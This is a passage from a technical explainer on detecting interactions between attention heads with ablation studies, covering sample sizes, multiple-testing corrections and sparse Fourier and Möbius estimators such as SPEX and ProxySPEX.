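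Reusing prompts can also increase the variance. In the earlier example of a pair that behaves like an OR on half the prompts and like an AND on the rest, only the two single-ablation outputs vary. They rise and fall together and have the same sign in the sum, so their errors add and the variance is twice what separate samples would give. Reuse is still worthwhile here because it gives a separate interaction value for each prompt.

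### How many prompts a study needs

The power of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. A common target is 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The significance threshold is at 1.96 standard errors, and the true effect must be another 0.84 beyond it for 80% of estimates to exceed the threshold.

Suppose the excess joint effect of two heads is 0.1 logits, and each run has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The excess on one prompt then has a standard deviation of √4 × 0.5 = 1, and the number of prompts is:

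(2.8 × 1 / 0.1)² ≈ 785

This is enough for one pair chosen in advance. A researcher who tests all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% level should expect about 515 false positives even if no heads interact. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.57 standard errors and the required number of prompts to about 2,900.

The next table extends the calculation to other orders, assuming that the effect is always 0.1 logits:

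| Order | Variance on one prompt | Prompts to test one set | Prompts to test every set of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 393 | 980 |
| 2 | 1 | 785 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,570 | 7,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 3,140 | 18,400 |

Most of the increase in the last column comes from noise. There are about 1,700 times as many quadruples as pairs, but correcting for the larger number of comparisons raises the threshold only from 4.57 to 5.94 standard errors.

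The extra prompts can make a feasible study take much longer. The estimate of 10 days for all pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B was for 120 prompts. With the effect and noise assumed here, the study would need 3,800 prompts and take about 330 days, or about 33 days if reusing prompts gives a correlation of 0.9. The real noise level depends on the model and task, so it makes sense to estimate it from a small pilot study first.

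### Gelman's factor of 16

Researchers in psychology and medicine have the same problem when they ask whether a treatment works better for one group than for another. Gelman (2018) argues in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that a study designed to detect a treatment's average effect is usually far too small to detect such a difference.

Suppose a treatment raises a score by 25 points in one group and by 15 in the other. The main effect is the average, 20, and the interaction is the difference, 10. With N people split evenly, the main effect compares two halves of the sample and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction compares four quarters and has a standard error of 4σ/√N. The interaction is half as large and has twice the standard error, so detecting it with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with 80% power for the main effect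 has only 10% power for the interaction.

The factor depends on the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Gelman's 2023 follow-up with the same title also considers effects of 30 and 10 in the two groups, where the interaction equals the main effect and the factor is 4. If the treatment works in only one group, the interaction is twice the main effect and both need the same sample size.

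The argument also applies to ablation, with a small change. The loss from ablating one component is the difference between two runs with everything else intact, rather than an average over the other component's states. Measuring an interaction half as large as this loss therefore takes 8 times as many prompts. Each prompt needs four runs instead of two, so the number of forward passes is again 16 times as large.

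But interactions between components that back each other up can be much larger than single effects. For the name mover L9H9, the interaction with the rest of the model is almost eight times as large as the effect of corrupting the head alone. If all runs are equally noisy, detecting that interaction takes about one fifteenth as many forward passes as detecting the single effect.

The research-methods blog Data Colada notes that people often infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't. This mistake makes small studies of interactions seem successful. For example, ablating a head might cause a loss of 0.25 logits when its partner is intact and 0.15 when its partner is ablated, each with an independent standard error of 0.1. Only the first loss is significant, but the difference between the losses is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, which is weak evidence of an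 interaction.

### Bonferroni or false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positives to 5%. This is appropriate if a single false positive would be a serious problem, for instance if a paper's main claim is that one head backs up another. For a long list of candidates, it may be better to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false.

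The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most 0.05 × r/m. The r interactions with the smallest p-values count as discoveries. The threshold is therefore less strict when many results are strong.

Suppose 200 of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs have an excess of 0.1 logits and the rest have none. With the same noise as before, 80% power requires:

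| Method | Threshold in standard errors | Prompts | Real interactions found | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 785 | 160 | 505 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 3.35 | 1,760 | 160 | 8 |
| Bonferroni | 4.57 | 2,900 | 160 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni is valid however the tests depend on each other. Benjamini-Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, and tests of pairs may not meet this condition. For example, an error in the loss from ablating one head affects the estimates for all 143 pairs that contain it. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence, but for this many pairs it divides the 5% by about 10.

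Neither correction shows that an interaction is large enough to matter. Few interactions in a trained network are exactly zero, so with enough prompts almost all of them become statistically significant. Estimates with confidence intervals are more informative than a list of significant pairs.

### Why the largest estimates are too large

Researchers tend to report the largest interactions they find. Some are large because of a real effect and others because of sampling error, so the reported values are too high on average. In Gelman's example with 10% power, the true interaction is 0.7 standard errors, but the estimates that reach significance average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value.

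Sampling error is a bigger problem when a researcher picks the largest of thousands of estimates. With 785 prompts, the estimated interaction between each pair of heads in GPT-2 small has a standard error of 0.036 logits. If no heads interacted, the largest of the 10,296 estimates would be about 0.14 logits, which is more than the effect the study was meant to detect.

Bonferroni correction excludes most of these false positives but doesn't adjust the size of the remaining estimates. With 785 prompts, the threshold is 0.16 logits. A pair with a true excess of 0.1 logits passes only 4% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages 0.18 logits. With 2,900 prompts, the same pair usually passes, and the estimates that pass are only about 6% too large on average.

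Selecting pairs on one set of prompts and estimating their interactions again on a held-out set removes this bias. The errors in the new estimates did not influence the selection, so they are as likely to be negative as positive. If the interaction index averages over sampled masks, the second estimate needs new masks too.

Splitting the study this way can also save compute. A researcher could measure all pairs on 785 prompts, keep the 500 largest, and test those on 2,240 new prompts with a Bonferroni correction for 500 tests. This takes less than a third of the forward passes needed to test every pair on 2,900 prompts. But a real interaction of 0.1 logits has to pass both stages, which lowers the power from 80% to about 64%.

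### Estimating interaction indices from sampled masks

The methods for estimating an interaction index from a sample of masks differ mainly in how much they learn from each measurement.

*Permutation sampling* restores the components one at a time in random order and measures the interaction between each two components adjacent in that order, given the components already restored. This works for the Shapley interaction index, but each order of 144 heads provides information on only 143 of the 10,296 pairs (1.4%) and 0.03% of the triples.

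*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the interaction index of a set S as a weighted sum of the outputs v(T) over all subsets T. The weight depends only on the size of T and on how many members of S it contains. One measurement can therefore update the estimates for all pairs at once. The estimates are unbiased, and the spread of the weighted outputs gives a standard error.

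The weakness of SHAP-IQ is that it averages whole outputs instead of differences between them. Large positive and negative terms have to cancel, and in a small sample they do so only roughly. Thies and colleagues show that the variance for order k ≥ 2 can grow in proportion to:

(size of v)² × n^(k − 1) / m

Here m is the number of sampled masks, and the researcher draws every subset size with equal probability. Suppose there are 144 heads and v(T) typically differs from v(∅) by 3 logits. With m = 10,000, the variance formula gives each pair's estimate a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits, which is five times the effect in the power calculation.

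*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by stratification, dividing the masks into more uniform groups and averaging within each. For a pair i, j, the groups depend on how many components are intact and on whether these include i, j, both or neither. Each mask belongs to exactly one group for every pair, so one measurement still updates the estimates for all pairs.

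In one example, SVARM-IQ estimated the interactions between 16 patches of a photograph for an image classifier. With 5,000 of the 65,536 possible measurements, its scores looked almost identical to the exact ones, while those from permutation sampling were visibly wrong. Stratification is harder with many components because it creates many groups. The proof that SVARM-IQ is unbiased assumes at least one measurement in each group, which a separate warm-up phase provides.

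*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to find the scores that best reproduce the measured outputs, giving more weight to some subset sizes than others. The researchers prove that with all subsets and the right weights, this gives the exact Shapley interaction index for pairs. For higher orders they offer a conjecture, which agrees with their numerical checks. The regression is often very accurate, but it needs at least as many measurements as there are unknown scores.

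For all pairs of GPT-2 small's heads, the methods compare as follows:

| Estimator | What one measurement contributes | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Part of the estimate for a few neighbouring pairs | About 20,700 for an average of one update per pair |
| SHAP-IQ | An update for every pair | No minimum, but many for precise estimates |
| SVARM-IQ | An update to one group average for every pair | 5.8 million for the full warm-up |
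| KernelSHAP-IQ | One equation in the regression | At least about 10,300 |

Measuring the excess of every pair directly in the otherwise intact model takes 10,441 measurements and introduces no error from sampling masks. These sampling estimators are therefore useful mainly when the question concerns an average over many states of the other heads, or when there are too many pairs to measure.

### ProxySHAP

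Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, first learns an approximation of v and then computes the interactions of that approximation exactly. It has four steps:

1. Measure v on a sample of masks.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict v from the mask. This is the proxy.
3. Compute the proxy's interaction indices.
4. If it is likely to help, estimate the interactions in the residual, the part of v that the proxy missed, and add them.

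The third step is fast because each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a simple condition, such as "heads 1 and 4 are intact and head 7 is ablated". An exact formula gives the interactions that each condition creates, so the algorithm only has to add them up across the leaves. Two heads can have a non-zero interaction in the proxy only if some path through a tree tests both. ProxySPEX, the method of Butler and colleagues, also trains trees but extracts Fourier coefficients from them, which takes much longer when the trees are deep.

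The fourth step relies on the index being linear, which means that the index of v is the index of the proxy plus the index of the residual. ProxySHAP estimates the residual's index with the same kind of weighted sum that SHAP-IQ uses. If the residual is a tenth as large as v, the variance of the estimate is a hundredth as large, so in the example with 144 heads the standard deviation would fall from about 0.5 to 0.05 logits.

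The correction removes the proxy's bias but adds noise, which can exceed the bias. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 players (the components or inputs under study), or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k − 1). For GPT-2 small's heads, n^(k − 1) is 144 for pairs and 20,736 for triples. The formula omits constant factors, and in their tests on medium-sized problems the condition held only with more than 10,000 masks. For pairwise Shapley interactions, the correction still helped with up to 90 players when there were enough masks, but for triples it made the estimates worse with more than 30 players, even with the largest number of masks tested.

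Thies and colleagues compared the estimators on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules and image-text pairs. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. It improved on ProxySPEX when there were few measurements and on KernelSHAP-IQ when there were many, and it ran on problems with more than 1,000 features. KernelSHAP-IQ was better for pairwise interactions on some datasets with about 30 features and many measurements.

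These results may not carry over to ablation studies, for two reasons. First, in many of the larger tabular problems, the model under study was a set of decision trees, which suits a tree proxy, although ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks. Second, the players were input features, such as words or image patches, rather than attention heads or neurons.

ProxySHAP can miss an interaction that appears only under rare masks. If a sample from the ten-component OR network doesn't include the one mask that changes the output, every measured output is the same and the trees learn a constant. Retraining on other subsets of the same masks would give the same answer, so the apparent error would be zero. Checking the surrogate fit (R²) on held-out masks would often reveal a poor proxy, but here it would do so only if the held-out masks included the rare one.

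The benchmarks also treat each v(S) as exact. In an ablation study, v(S) is an average over prompts, and adding masks doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts. With enough masks, the estimate converges to the index for those prompts. Repeating the whole procedure with new prompts and new masks gives a better estimate of the total error.

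## Recovering a small number of interactions with Fourier and Möbius transforms

SHAP-IQ and similar estimators keep a separate score for every set of components under study. That is manageable for the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but the heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 178 million triples and about 9 trillion sets of five. If only a few hundred of those sets matter, identifying them directly would be better.

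Forty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one set among 9 trillion, so the number of candidates is less of an obstacle than it seems. The difficulty is finding ablations that provide such answers for all the important sets at once. Robert Dorfman described a similar problem in 1943, when he noted that doctors testing soldiers for syphilis could pool blood samples from many men, since a negative result clears everyone in the pool. This is called group testing, and it saves the most tests when few people are infected. Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to Möbius coefficients.

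### Bins, collisions and peeling

A Möbius coefficient a(T) enters the output only when every component in T is intact. If a researcher picks a few components and runs the model under every combination of their states, leaving all the others intact, applying the Möbius formula to the outputs gives one total for each subset of the chosen components. This total is the sum of the coefficients of all sets whose overlap with the chosen components is exactly that subset. Signal-processing researchers call this *aliasing*. We can think of each subset as a bin of coefficients whose sum is all the researcher sees.

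Take a network with four components and three non-zero coefficients, which the researcher doesn't know:

a(1) = 2, a(1, 3, 4) = 3, a(2, 3, 4) = 4

The researcher varies components 1 and 2 while 3 and 4 stay intact. The output is 0 with both ablated, 5 with component 1 intact and component 2 ablated, 4 with component 2 intact and component 1 ablated, and 9 with both intact. The totals are therefore 5 for the {1} bin, 4 for the {2} bin, and 9 − 5 − 4 + 0 = 0 for the {1, 2} bin.

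To find out what is in a bin, the researcher repeats the four runs with one more component ablated. This removes the coefficients of all sets that contain the extra component. If the bin holds a single coefficient, its total either drops to zero, which means that the component belongs to the set, or stays the same, which means that it doesn't. Any other result indicates a collision between several coefficients. The researcher then does the same with components 3 and 4 as the varied pair:

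| Varied components | Bin | Total | Total after an extra ablation | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {1} | 5 | 2 without 3, 2 without 4 | A collision |
| 1 and 2 | {2} | 4 | 0 without 3, 0 without 4 | a(2, 3, 4) = 4 |
| 3 and 4 | ∅ | 2 | 0 without 1, 2 without 2 | a(1) = 2 |
| 3 and 4 | {3, 4} | 7 | 4 without 1, 3 without 2 | A collision |

The coefficient of {1, 3, 4} collides with another in both groups of runs. But the researcher now knows that a(2, 3, 4) is 4 and that it is also in the last bin, so they can subtract it there. The three totals for that bin change from 7, 4 and 3 to 3, 0 and 3. The last total doesn't change because ablating component 2 had already removed a(2, 3, 4). The remaining 3 disappears when component 1 is ablated but not when component 2 is, so it belongs to {1, 3, 4}. This subtraction step is called *peeling*. In larger problems, each coefficient that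 the researcher identifies may resolve collisions in other bins and reveal further coefficients to subtract.

### How many measurements the sparse Möbius transform needs

The example uses 15 of the 16 possible masks, so it saves almost nothing. The savings are greater in larger networks, because the number of bins only needs to grow with the number of non-zero coefficients, K, not the number of subsets. Kang and colleagues use three groups of runs, each with roughly K bins, and test every bin with n extra ablations, so the number of measurements grows in proportion to K × n. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 non-zero coefficients, the method recovered all the coefficients from about 100,000 of the 10^301 possible masks.

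If every interaction involves at most t components, group testing reduces the number of extra ablations. Suppose a bin holds the coefficient of a single unknown head out of 1,024. The researcher can number the heads from 0 to 1,023 in binary and run ten tests, each ablating the 512 heads that have a 1 in a particular digit. The bin's total drops to zero exactly when the unknown head has a 1 in that digit, so the ten tests reveal its number. Identifying a set of up to t heads takes more tests, on the order of t log n, so the total number of ablations is O(Kt log n).

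The bins must also change in this case. If the researcher varies eight individual heads out of 1,024, then 98% of all pairs contain none of the eight and fall into the same bin. The low-order version therefore switches large overlapping groups of heads on and off, and a set's bin depends on which groups its members belong to.

Both results assume that the non-zero coefficients are placed at random. For the O(Kn) result, every subset is equally likely, so a typical interaction among 1,024 heads would involve about 512 of them. For the O(Kt log n) result, every set of up to t heads is equally likely. With t = 3, 99.7% of the interactions would be triples, because triples far outnumber pairs.

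Real interactions are probably more clustered. Kang and colleagues mention that words with strong pairwise interactions are likely to appear together in important triples. They argue that a more specialised algorithm could exploit such patterns. That seems right, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. Overlapping sets also tend to share bins, as {1} and {1, 3, 4} did in the example.

### Why SPEX uses the Fourier basis

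Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the sparse Möbius transform fails in practice because it amplifies noise. This noise includes the error from the choice of prompts and the many small coefficients that the method treats as zero. SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) searches for Fourier coefficients instead.

Suppose a researcher runs all 256 combinations of eight components, and each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ. Two of the components have a Möbius coefficient of a and take part in no larger interaction. The Möbius formula for the pair uses only four of the 256 outputs, so its error is 2σ. The Fourier formula averages all 256 with plus and minus signs, which gives an error of σ/16. The Fourier coefficient is smaller, at a/4, but its error relative to its size is still eight times lower than the Möbius coefficient's. Running all combinations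 of more components reduces the Fourier error further, while the Möbius error stays at 2σ.

Small errors in the outputs remain small in the Fourier coefficients because the Fourier basis is orthonormal. Its parity functions all have the same size and are uncorrelated over the full set of masks.

### How SPEX chooses its masks

SPEX creates bins with imaginary switches, usually eight. It gives each head a random eight-digit binary code that determines which switches control it. The head is intact if an odd number of those switches are on, and ablated otherwise. The 256 possible settings produce 256 masks, each ablating roughly half of the heads.

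A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs then gives 256 bins. Each set's bin is the XOR of its members' codes. For example, the interaction between heads with the codes 10110010 and 00110001 is in bin 10000011, which has a 1 wherever the two codes differ. Two sets collide if their combined codes are the same. SPEX repeats the process with three independent assignments of codes, so a coefficient that collides under one assignment may be alone in its bin under another.

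The next step is to identify the set in each bin. SPEX runs the 256 masks again but flips the state of certain heads in all of them, so that intact heads become ablated and vice versa. This leaves the size of every coefficient unchanged but reverses its sign if an odd number of the heads in its set were flipped. Each rerun therefore shows whether the set in each bin contains an odd or even number of the flipped heads.

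SPEX chooses which heads to flip using BCH codes, which were developed to correct errors in digital communication. A sender adds check digits to a message, each recording whether a certain group of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. If a few digits change on the way, the receiver can identify them from the pattern of failed checks. For each group of digits, SPEX flips the corresponding heads. The hidden set corresponds to the corrupted digits, so a standard decoding algorithm can find its members without searching through the possible sets.

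The code also tolerates some noise. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the number of members in the set plus the number of misread signs is at most t, the number of errors the code can correct. In their experiments t is 5, so SPEX can identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but can identify a set of five only if every sign is right. A refinement that also uses how clear each sign is can succeed in some cases with more errors. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other groups by peeling, as in the Möbius version.

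With C groups and b switches, the number of measurements is about:

C × 2^b × t × log₂ n

For the standard settings of C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to 3 × 256 × 5 × 10 = 38,400 measurements. The upper bound is about 43,000, because a code for 1,024 heads needs up to 55 check digits and SPEX also runs the unflipped masks. At 1.7 seconds per mask, 38,400 measurements take 18 hours on one GPU. Measuring all pairs of heads would take 10 days and all triples 9.6 years, whereas SPEX can find interactions of up to five heads.

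With three groups of 256 bins, SPEX can recover at most 768 large coefficients, because each coefficient has to be alone in a bin at some point and each bin can isolate only one. Collisions usually cause problems well before that limit. More switches would help, but each one doubles the number of model runs.

When the list of possible terms is short enough, Kang and colleagues recommend considering a simpler method, which is to fit every term with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. For example, if a researcher cares only about the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, a computer can easily list all 10,441 terms. The LASSO can also work with fewer measurements than terms, as long as few of the terms matter.

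### Why chosen masks are better than random ones

SPEX needs its elaborate design to limit computation. The LASSO works with random masks, which may contain enough information to determine the interactions, but extracting it can take far too long.

Computer scientists study this in the *noisy parity problem*. For example, a network of 1,024 heads might output +1 if an even number of five particular heads are intact and −1 otherwise, plus some noise. With random masks, knowing the state of four of the five heads doesn't help predict the output, because the fifth is equally likely to make it +1 or −1. A researcher therefore can't find the five heads by building up from smaller sets. A few hundred masks may be enough to confirm the right set of five, but finding it means searching among 9 trillion candidates. Some algorithms are faster than trying every set, but the known ones still take time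 that grows as a power of n, with an exponent that rises with the size of the hidden set. Without noise the problem would be easy, since it reduces to a system of linear equations.

If the researcher can choose the masks, the noise hardly matters. They can start from any mask, flip one head and check whether the output changes sign. It does so exactly when the head is one of the five. Testing every head this way takes about 1,000 comparisons, and repeating them from several starting masks averages out the noise. Flipping groups of heads according to a BCH code reduces the 1,000 comparisons to about 50.

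Random masks have practical advantages, though. They work with any fitting method, and researchers can add more at any time or reuse results from masks that others have run. For example, one study of image classifiers looked for interactions among 50,000 training images using the results of 300,000 models that another team had trained on random halves of the data. Random masks are also sufficient if interactions among many components come with detectable interactions among smaller subsets of them.

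### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from two tasks, classifying film reviews and matching images to captions, until it explained more than 90% of the variance in the output. In the resulting lists of large Fourier coefficients, most interactions between parts of the model's input appeared together with their smaller subsets.

They measure this with the *direct subset rate*. Each set in the list is scored by removing one member at a time and calculating what fraction of the resulting subsets are also in the list. The rate is the average score. If the list consists of ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1. The pair scores ½, because {1} is in the list but {3} isn't, so the rate is 7/8. In both tasks the rate was above 80% regardless of how many coefficients the list contained.

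This figure is inflated because single inputs always score 1 if the constant term ∅ is in the list. A list with ∅, 59 single inputs and 40 pairs has a rate of 80% even if only half of the pairs' members appear on their own. A stricter measure, which requires all smaller subsets to be in the list, also remained high, but single inputs inflate it in the same way. A separate rate for each order would be more informative.

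The hierarchy assumption is also fairly easy to satisfy. An AND or OR of k components has Fourier coefficients of equal size for all subsets of those components, except for the constant in the OR, so both chains and backups are hierarchical in this basis. The main exceptions are functions that resemble parity. Statisticians imposed hierarchy constraints on regression models long before ProxySPEX, and *CUBE* (2025) lists several examples from 2010 onwards.

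ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy in three steps:

1. Run the model on random masks.
2. Train *gradient boosted trees* to predict the output from the mask. These are decision trees that the algorithm adds one at a time, each fitted to the error that the previous ones left.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks above. An optional regression then adjusts their values.

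Decision trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. If component 1 has an effect of its own, a tree is likely to split on it first. It can then split on component 2 within a branch where component 2 also matters. A random forest, which averages separately grown trees, was less accurate, as were a small neural network and the LASSO.

The third step computes the coefficients of each tree from the leaves upwards. At a split on component i, let L(S) and R(S) be the coefficients of S in the branches where i is ablated and intact, respectively. In the combined tree, the coefficient of S is (L(S) + R(S)) / 2 and the coefficient of S ∪ {i} is (L(S) − R(S)) / 2. For a tree that outputs 1 only if components 1 and 2 are both intact, the coefficients are ¼ for the empty set and for the pair, and −¼ for each single component. The calculation is exact, but Thies and colleagues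 point out that the coefficients describe the trees rather than the model.

ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs in the two tasks. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for the film reviews and fivefold for the images, because training the trees also takes time. Its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of the LASSO fitted to single inputs, on average over four datasets.

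All of these results concern inputs, which were words, sentences or image patches. The models included a small sentiment classifier and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most other evidence for SPEX also concerns inputs. In one case study, GPT-4o mini answered a trivial variant of the trolley problem wrongly 92% of the time, and SPEX attributed the error to an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the errors, while replacing only "trolley" made little difference. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) applies SPEX to tabular data.

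There is no strong reason to expect attention heads to behave like words. Grammar ties nearby words in a sentence together, and every word affects the output through the same trained network. Heads form chains and backups across layers, and dropout may have trained them to compensate for each other. Butler and colleagues did not measure the direct subset rate for heads.

### The attention-head experiment

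Butler and colleagues ran ProxySPEX on attention heads in one experiment, which is also the source of the speed of 1.7 seconds per mask. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and the 231 high-school US history questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They fitted the method on 120 questions and tested it on the other 111.

They studied layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16, and 30 to 32 as three separate groups of 96 heads. For each group, they measured the model's accuracy on the 120 questions under 5,000 random masks, leaving heads outside the group intact.

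The main test was pruning, which means removing heads while keeping accuracy as high as possible. The researchers compared three ways of deciding which heads to keep:

- *LASSO*: fit an additive model to the 5,000 results and keep the heads with the best scores.
- *ProxySPEX*: fit a model with interactions to the same results, and use an optimisation program to find the subset with the highest predicted accuracy.
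- *Best of 5,000*: try 5,000 random subsets of the required size and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

ProxySPEX had the highest accuracy on the test questions for all three groups of layers and all three pruning levels. Butler, Kang and colleagues report that the pruned model sometimes did better on this task than the original. Because the LASSO used the same data, the comparison suggests that interactions between heads are large enough to affect which heads one should remove.

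The comparison with random search is less informative, because the best score among 5,000 subsets on 120 questions is partly due to chance. The test set is also small, with 111 questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, although differences between methods are somewhat more precise because all the methods answer the same questions.

In the same experiment, interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the fitted model's variance in deeper layers, while heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. The choice of score, like the scaling of the remaining heads, may have added some interaction. Accuracy counts each question as right or wrong, so two heads whose effects add up in the logits can appear to interact if the answer changes only when both are removed.

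Groups of three layers are too narrow to reveal many of the interactions that circuit studies describe. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token head L3H0 and the S-inhibition head L8H6 are five layers apart, so no such group would contain both. The 5,000 masks for 96 heads are close to 8 × n log₂ n, the largest number that Butler and colleagues used for inputs. By the same rule, covering all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at once would take about 82,000 masks, or 39 hours on one GPU. SPEX requires fewer masks than that at its standard settings, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to problems of this size.

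### Searching all the heads without interactions

The closest follow-up on components is by Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026). In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, they searched all the heads of six Llama and Qwen models by ablating random subsets of heads, measuring accuracy on a task and fitting a LASSO with one coefficient per head. The method treats interactions as noise. It assumes that only a few heads matter for a given task and that their effects approximately add up when the rest of the model is close to its normal state.

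In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 masks were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but by only 1 point on general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX on this task. With 300 masks over all 1,024 heads, their method found five heads about as important as those ProxySPEX found with 500 masks over 96 heads. However, because of limited computing power, they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the masks that Butler and colleagues had used.

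Finding important heads therefore doesn't necessarily require modelling interactions. But the same study contains evidence that the heads do interact. It includes two slower searches as baselines. One ablates each head alone and picks the five with the largest effects. The other picks the most important head, ablates it, and then tests all the remaining heads again before picking the next. If effects were additive, both would choose the same five heads, apart from ties. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were quite different:

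| Task | Drop in score, heads ranked once | Drop in score, heads tested again after each pick |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

Some of the gap may be noise from the small samples of questions, but a difference of almost 28 points for swearing probably reflects interactions, such as heads that become important once others are removed. An additive fit can rank heads well and still fail to predict the effect of removing several together.

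Bair and colleagues also found a few "universal" heads that many tasks depend on, which would make it hard to run SPEX on a whole model. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating either L1H29 or L1H31 lowers average maths accuracy by 81 points, and ablating L1H29 makes the model repeat itself. SPEX's masks ablate each head about half the time, so about three quarters of them would remove at least one of these two heads. Accuracy in those runs would be so low that ablating other heads could barely change it. Excluding the universal heads from the candidates for ablation would avoid this problem.

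### When there is no hierarchy

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on an artificial function that is sparse but not hierarchical. The function has ten nonzero Fourier coefficients, each for a random set of five inputs, and none for smaller sets. The boosted trees performed poorly on it but very well on a similar function that included all the subsets of those sets.

This is the noisy parity problem again. No single input affects the average output, so splitting a tree on one of the five relevant inputs is no more useful at first than splitting on any other. The tree would have to split on several of the five by chance before any split improved its predictions. SPEX is better suited to such functions because its flips reveal the members of a set directly, even when its subsets have no effects of their own.

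A researcher can check for this problem by measuring R² on new masks. If R² is low, the trees have missed something, and the interactions found with them may be misleading. But a low R² doesn't show what is missing, since many small interactions or too few masks could also cause it.

### When many components back each other up

Interactions among backup components are hierarchical, but they aren't sparse when the group is large. In the ten-component OR, all the Fourier coefficients except the constant are so small that SPEX would treat them as noise, and there are more of them than its 768 bins could separate. The Möbius coefficients are larger but just as numerous.

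Decision trees describe the OR more naturally. A tree can represent it with ten splits in a row. If component 1 is intact, the output is 1; if not, the tree checks component 2, and so on. But ProxySPEX converts its trees to Fourier coefficients and keeps only the largest, which in this case discards most of the function. Converting the Fourier coefficients to the OR basis, where one coefficient would be enough, works only if the smaller Fourier coefficients have been kept.

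The trees, like those in ProxySHAP, can also miss an interaction that appears only under rare masks. A random mask has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ablating all eleven name movers and backups of the IOI circuit, so 5,000 masks include about two or three such cases, which are hard to distinguish from noise.

Larger models may spread redundancy over many more heads than that. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction, the ability to predict repeated text by copying what came next the first time. Ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition, depending on the model. The loss was only 3.6% in GPT-2 large, but ablating the wider community of heads that the paper identified, 184 of the model's 720, removed the whole benefit. Ablating random sets of 184 heads removed 20% to 24%, so the number of heads ablated doesn't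 explain all the damage.

The joint effect of the 184 heads could come from a single interaction among all of them or from the sum of many small pairwise interactions. The second case would be low-degree but not sparse, since 184 heads form 16,836 pairs. Either case would be difficult for a method that looks for a few hundred large coefficients. The community in Pythia-2.8B was larger, with 443 of 1,024 heads, but the paper found no comparable set of heads outside it to use as a control.

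### When the fit is good only for damaged models

A surrogate with a high R² may still be wrong about the intact model that people use. R² is usually measured over random masks, which ablate half of the candidates on average and very rarely leave the model nearly intact.

For example, suppose that 20 heads each add 0.5 to the output, and that a chain of ten other heads adds 1 if all ten are intact. With random masks, the variance from the 20 heads is 1.25. The chain is almost always broken, so its variance is only 0.001. A surrogate that ignores the chain has an R² of more than 99.9%. Yet in the intact model, ablating any head of the chain lowers the output by 1, twice as much as ablating one of the other 20. The surrogate predicts no change.

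Similarly, in the IOI task, the heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated. A surrogate fitted to heavily ablated models might get the sign of these heads' contribution wrong.

The attention-head experiment is less exposed to this problem than its 50% ablation rate suggests. Its masks ablate half of a group of 96 heads but leave the other 928 intact, so the model loses only about 5% of its heads. The pruning results also test the surrogate on the kind of masks that matter for pruning. A study that ablated half of all 1,024 heads would have neither advantage.

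Researchers who use trees or the LASSO can draw masks that keep each head intact with a probability of, say, 0.95. The parity functions then become correlated, which makes the coefficients harder to interpret and more sensitive to noise, but the surrogate describes models closer to the original. SPEX's codes and flips ablate every candidate head about half the time, so its users can only keep more of the model intact by choosing fewer candidates.

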